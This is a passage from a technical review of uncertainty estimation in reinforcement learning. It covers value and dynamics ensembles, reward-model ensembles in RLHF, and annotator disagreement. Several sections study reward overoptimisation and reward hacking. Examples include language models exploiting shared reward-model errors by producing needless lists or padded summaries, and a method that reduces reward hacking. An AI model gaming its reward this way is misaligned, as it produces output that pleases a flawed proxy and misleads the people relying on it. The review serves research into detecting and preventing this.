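Outcome noise can also add to the disagreement. If each value network learns from its own ten trips on the noisy route, the average payoffs in their training data will have a variance of about 2 across networks. Disagreement in a value ensemble can therefore come from outcome noise, dynamics uncertainty or reward uncertainty.

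Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, use an ensemble in which each network predicts a distribution of returns, so they can separate the spread within the average distribution from the disagreement between networks. They also add the squared distance between the prediction and the target, to catch errors that the networks share. If every network predicts 5 and the target is 9, the disagreement is zero but the squared distance is 16.

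Their agent uses the ratio of epistemic uncertainty to noise to choose which past experiences to learn from again. On 57 Atari games, it significantly outperformed agents that used more common rules. But the agent's predictions are compared with a target that contains the reward it received, so the comparison can't reveal that the designed reward is wrong.

### Where a learned dynamics model can be trusted

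Dynamics are easier to check than rewards because the agent can compare each prediction with what happened next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) used an ensemble of networks, each predicting a normal distribution, for planning.

Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, use such an ensemble to decide where an agent can rely on its learned model. Their agent simulates possible futures but stops each one when the networks' disagreement passes a threshold. They assume that the networks are flexible enough for disagreement to indicate error.

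Small errors can still add up over many steps. Suppose two networks predict that a robot will move 4 or 6 centimetres per step, each with a noise variance of 1. A common method picks one network at random for each step, which gives a variance of 2 per step. After ten steps the variance is 20, but noise accounts for only 10 of it, so the simulated movement is more random than the real movement.

The group's method, Infoprop, merges the two predictions into one with a mean of 5 and a variance of 1. It tracks the disagreement separately, as information lost about the real environment, and ends the imagined path when the accumulated loss is too large. A one-wheeled robot trained this way outperformed a conventional controller after 11 minutes of real-world practice. In other work the group describes, a safety filter trained in the learned model led to roughly 100 times fewer failures than earlier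 methods that can handle similarly complex systems.

The ensemble in this work measures uncertainty only about the dynamics. A robot that can predict exactly how flowers bend under its wheels would therefore be well inside the trusted region while crossing the flower bed.

Disagreement is less reliable when the agent learns from images. Dreamer, a widely used agent, compresses images into an internal state and predicts future states from it. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied this type of model on four simulated movement tasks, with five training runs per task. They used the model to predict 50 steps ahead, then carried out the same actions in the simulator and compared the predicted and simulated body positions.

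When predictions started from unfamiliar states, the disagreement among five networks was high at first but soon fell to the level for familiar states, while the error in the predicted positions kept growing. The predicted paths drifted towards familiar states, whether or not the robot could have reached them. The networks could then give similar predictions for the next step from a state that the robot wasn't in.

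### Four reasons for spread in reward labels

Language models usually learn from a *reward model*, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of replies. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer a robot's short path through flowers to a detour around them. The formula fits this with a reward difference of log(60/40), or about 0.41, but several situations could produce the same split.

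If 60 of 100 people choose the short path, everyone might slightly prefer it and answer inconsistently, or 60 people might always prefer it and 40 might always prefer the detour. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases. Each person's two answers would always match if preferences are firm, but would match only 52% of the time if each answer is independent and has a 60% chance of being the short path.

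The split might also be a poor estimate if there are few labels. The standard error of the 60% figure is about 15 percentage points with 10 labels and about 1.5 with 1,000. The clips may also leave out something that matters, such as whether the flowers are weeds or a rare species. People then have to guess, and they may guess differently or all make the same wrong guess.

| Source of spread | Do more labels of the same kind reduce it? | What else helps |
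|---|---|---|
| Random labelling error | No, but the errors average out | Repeated questions, more careful labellers |
| Stable disagreement between people | No, but its size becomes clearer | Recording who gave each answer |
| Too little data | Yes | Choosing more informative comparisons |
| Missing information in the comparison | No | Showing people what was missing |

*Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) draws a related distinction by treating annotation as a measurement. Disagreement between reliable, confident annotators indicates uncertainty in what they are judging, while low reliability or confidence indicates uncertainty in the measurement.

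The usual reward model does not make this division. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the model assumes all annotators share one underlying preference, although they may differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. It therefore attributes the whole 60–40 split to randomness in people's choices. With enough labels, all the networks in an ensemble would agree on the difference of 0.41, even if the people remained as divided as before.

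### What reward-model ensembles catch

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether disagreement between reward models could be used to stop a language model from exploiting errors in its reward. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgement and labelled the training data. The researchers trained five much smaller reward models on these labels, each with a different random seed. In some tests, they also reversed 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree about that much.

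They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. One test used best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n replies and the one with the highest combined score is kept. With reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final result over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious rules (the lowest score and the mean with the variance penalty) prevented the true score from falling as n rose to 12,500, but the mean alone did not when labels were noisy.

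The cautious rules also helped when the researchers trained the language model by reinforcement learning, but they prevented over-optimisation only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. Without an ensemble, preventing it required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

These tests cover random labelling error and limited data. Reversing labels at random doesn't create groups of people with different preferences, and every label came from the same simulated judge.

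In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data for two of their three tasks and varied the networks more thoroughly. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then made five reward models from each one for every task, giving 25 per task and size. The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 replies, they gave the top score to different replies more than half the time.

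The researchers then compared ensembles of five reward models on a summarisation task. The table covers ensembles of their largest reward models, which selected summaries by mean score. It shows how often an even larger reward model preferred the selected summary to one from the original language model.

| Reward used to select the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
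| Five models with different pretraining | 90.0% |

Ensembles did not remove errors that all five members shared. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies were lists. After reinforcement learning with the ensemble, about half were. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length and copied more of the source. Summaries from models trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

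The numerical example below shows why cautious rules can't correct a shared error. Each reply has five scores, and the last column uses the variance penalty that worked best in Coste and colleagues' best-of-n tests.

| Reply | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0.5 from every model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Off-topic answer | 2, 2, 2, 2, −3 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
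| Needless list | 3 from every model | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The cautious rules reject the off-topic answer, but every rule selects the needless list. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad replies but underestimate it far from the training data, where the networks may all extrapolate in the same way. By contrast, the Bayesian robot in the lava example stayed as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

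Disagreement between scores can also be an artefact, because rewards have no fixed zero. One model may score a pair of replies 5 and 4 while another scores them 1 and 0, yet both score the first reply one point higher. Eisenstein and colleagues correct for this with a small training penalty that keeps the sum of each pair's scores near zero.

### Newer work on reward models

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three combination rules from one formula. The cautious score for a reply is

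−β · log E[exp(−r/β)]

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. A very large β gives the mean and a very small one gives the lowest score. In between, the score is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. For the off-topic answer, it is 0.78 at β = 10 and −1.4 at β = 1.

The formula uses only the distribution of scores, so it would give the same result if the five scores for the off-topic answer came from five people instead of five networks. But more data might bring the networks into agreement, whereas the people might never agree.

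*RewardUQ* (2026) compares common ways of estimating a reward model's epistemic uncertainty. Each method gives every reply a score and an interval around it. A prediction that one reply is better than another counts as confident when their intervals don't overlap, as with scores of 3 ± 1 and 0 ± 1. The evaluation rewards confident correct predictions, penalises confident wrong ones, and checks whether the predicted probabilities match how often people prefer each reply.

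Model size and the choice of starting network mattered most. The study suggests that most earlier work would have benefited from starting with networks already tuned for reward modelling. This fits an older result by Gleave and Irving, which *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) summarises. Giving one shared network several output layers improved calibration, but better calibration was only weakly related to performance on summarisation. Held-out human choices are also a limited test, because they can't expose errors in the labels themselves.

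### Hidden context and divided preferences

*Hidden context* is anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input, including who is choosing. In 2023, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proposed *distributional preference learning*, which predicts a distribution of scores for each reply instead of a single number.

Suppose half of users would score a reply 9 and the other half would score it 0, while everyone would score a second reply 5. The means are 4.5 and 5, so a model that predicts only means gives the replies similar scores. A model that predicts the full distribution of scores could show that users disagree about the first. The difference between the replies explains less than 1% of the variance in scores, which suggests that something hidden accounts for the rest.

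According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), the method uses explained variance in this way to detect hidden context. Its developers also showed that modelling the variation can make a language model less vulnerable to some attempts to get around its safety training.

Comparisons alone can't determine how large the variation is. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study models that give each reply a normal distribution of scores, with mean r and standard deviation s. The probability that people prefer A to B is

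Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Multiplying every r and s by 10 leaves this unchanged. If both replies have s = 1 and their means differ by 1, people prefer A 76% of the time, and the same is true if both have s = 10 and the means differ by 10.

Fang and colleagues prove that two extra labels per reply solve the problem. Each label records whether the reply's score is above a fixed threshold. If the score is above 3 with probability 84% and above 7 with probability 16%, then 3 and 7 are each one standard deviation from the mean, so r = 5 and s = 2. The method improved reward models and the language models trained with them on four datasets where annotators often disagreed.

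Such labels are scarce, so the researchers generated them with other reward models and language models as judges. A single judge's score doesn't measure how many people would rate a reply highly, so the learned s may not match the real spread of opinion.

An ensemble can also be built to represent disagreement between people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a set of reward functions in which the share that scores one reply above another matches the share of annotators who prefer that reply. If 60% of people prefer the short path, 60% of the functions should score it higher. As labels accumulate, the spread of this ensemble should stay the same, whereas the spread of an ordinary ensemble should shrink.

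Whether disagreement between people counts as noise depends on whose wishes the agent is trying to follow. Suppose half of all people mind flattened flowers. After asking 1,000 strangers whether they mind, a robot still gives its new owner a 50% chance of minding. If it asks the owner once, and the owner's answers are right 90% of the time, it can be 90% sure whether the owner minds. As Young points out, whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on how the learner collects data.

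*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies this idea to reward models. It assumes that each type of person has its own reward function, and trains a model to infer a new person's function from a few of their comparisons. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) learns a shared set of directions along which preferences vary, without needing to know who gave each label. It contrasts this approach with distributional preference learning, which aims mainly to detect hidden context rather than to build policies for new users.

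*Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that a method can model the diverse preferences of several groups and still reduce the acceptable answers to a single target.

### Do estimates of noise and ignorance come apart?

Most tests of this question use classification tasks and measure noise by how much annotators disagree. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) compared many methods on images labeled by several people. No method was outstanding at predicting how much people disagreed, and a decomposition with a strong theoretical motivation did worse than expected. One distance-based method's estimates were uncorrelated with human disagreement. According to the paper, this is a strength because the method then measures epistemic uncertainty more cleanly.

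In a newer test on facial expressions, *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) found that annotator disagreement had a correlation of 0.657 with the estimate of noise and 0.586 with the epistemic estimate. The difference is statistically clear, but both estimates mostly track the same human disagreement. Some of this overlap may be real, since a face that people disagree about may also be harder for a network to learn.

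Training a model on labels of annotator disagreement can improve its estimate of noise. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.785 for the noise estimate when the model learned from these labels, compared with 0.523 and 0.356 for two alternatives that did not use them. The corresponding correlation for the epistemic estimate barely changed across the three methods, staying between 0.279 and 0.287, but correlations this low are weak evidence that the estimate measures missing knowledge.

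Annotator disagreement combines labelling errors with stable differences in opinion, so even a perfect score on these tests would leave those two sources mixed.

### Measuring both in one agent

Some agents in small environments, such as Ma and Lee's agent and Monitored MBIE-EB, already measure reward and dynamics uncertainty separately. But they learn about the reward by observing it, not from human judgements.

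*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) measures two kinds of uncertainty in one neural network agent, disagreement in an ensemble of value estimates and variation between the annotators who supplied preferences. Using both to reduce the agent's reliance on doubtful rewards cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% compared with nine other methods, on simple decision tasks and simulated robots. The two measurements separate epistemic uncertainty from annotator noise, but they don't separate reward uncertainty from dynamics uncertainty, because the value ensemble's disagreement reflects both. The tests of RUNE compared reward disagreement with dynamics disagreement, but only as alternative exploration methods.

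It is unclear whether anyone has measured reward and dynamics uncertainty side by side in a large agent that learns its reward from people. Berger and colleagues separate the two kinds of *error* in one agent. Their model predicted rewards accurately when new images kept correcting its internal state, but systematically overestimated them when it imagined the whole path. The same reward network made both sets of predictions, so the excess came mainly from the imagined states. This check relied on a simulator that could supply the correct reward for every action, and no such simulator is available when the true reward is what a person wants.
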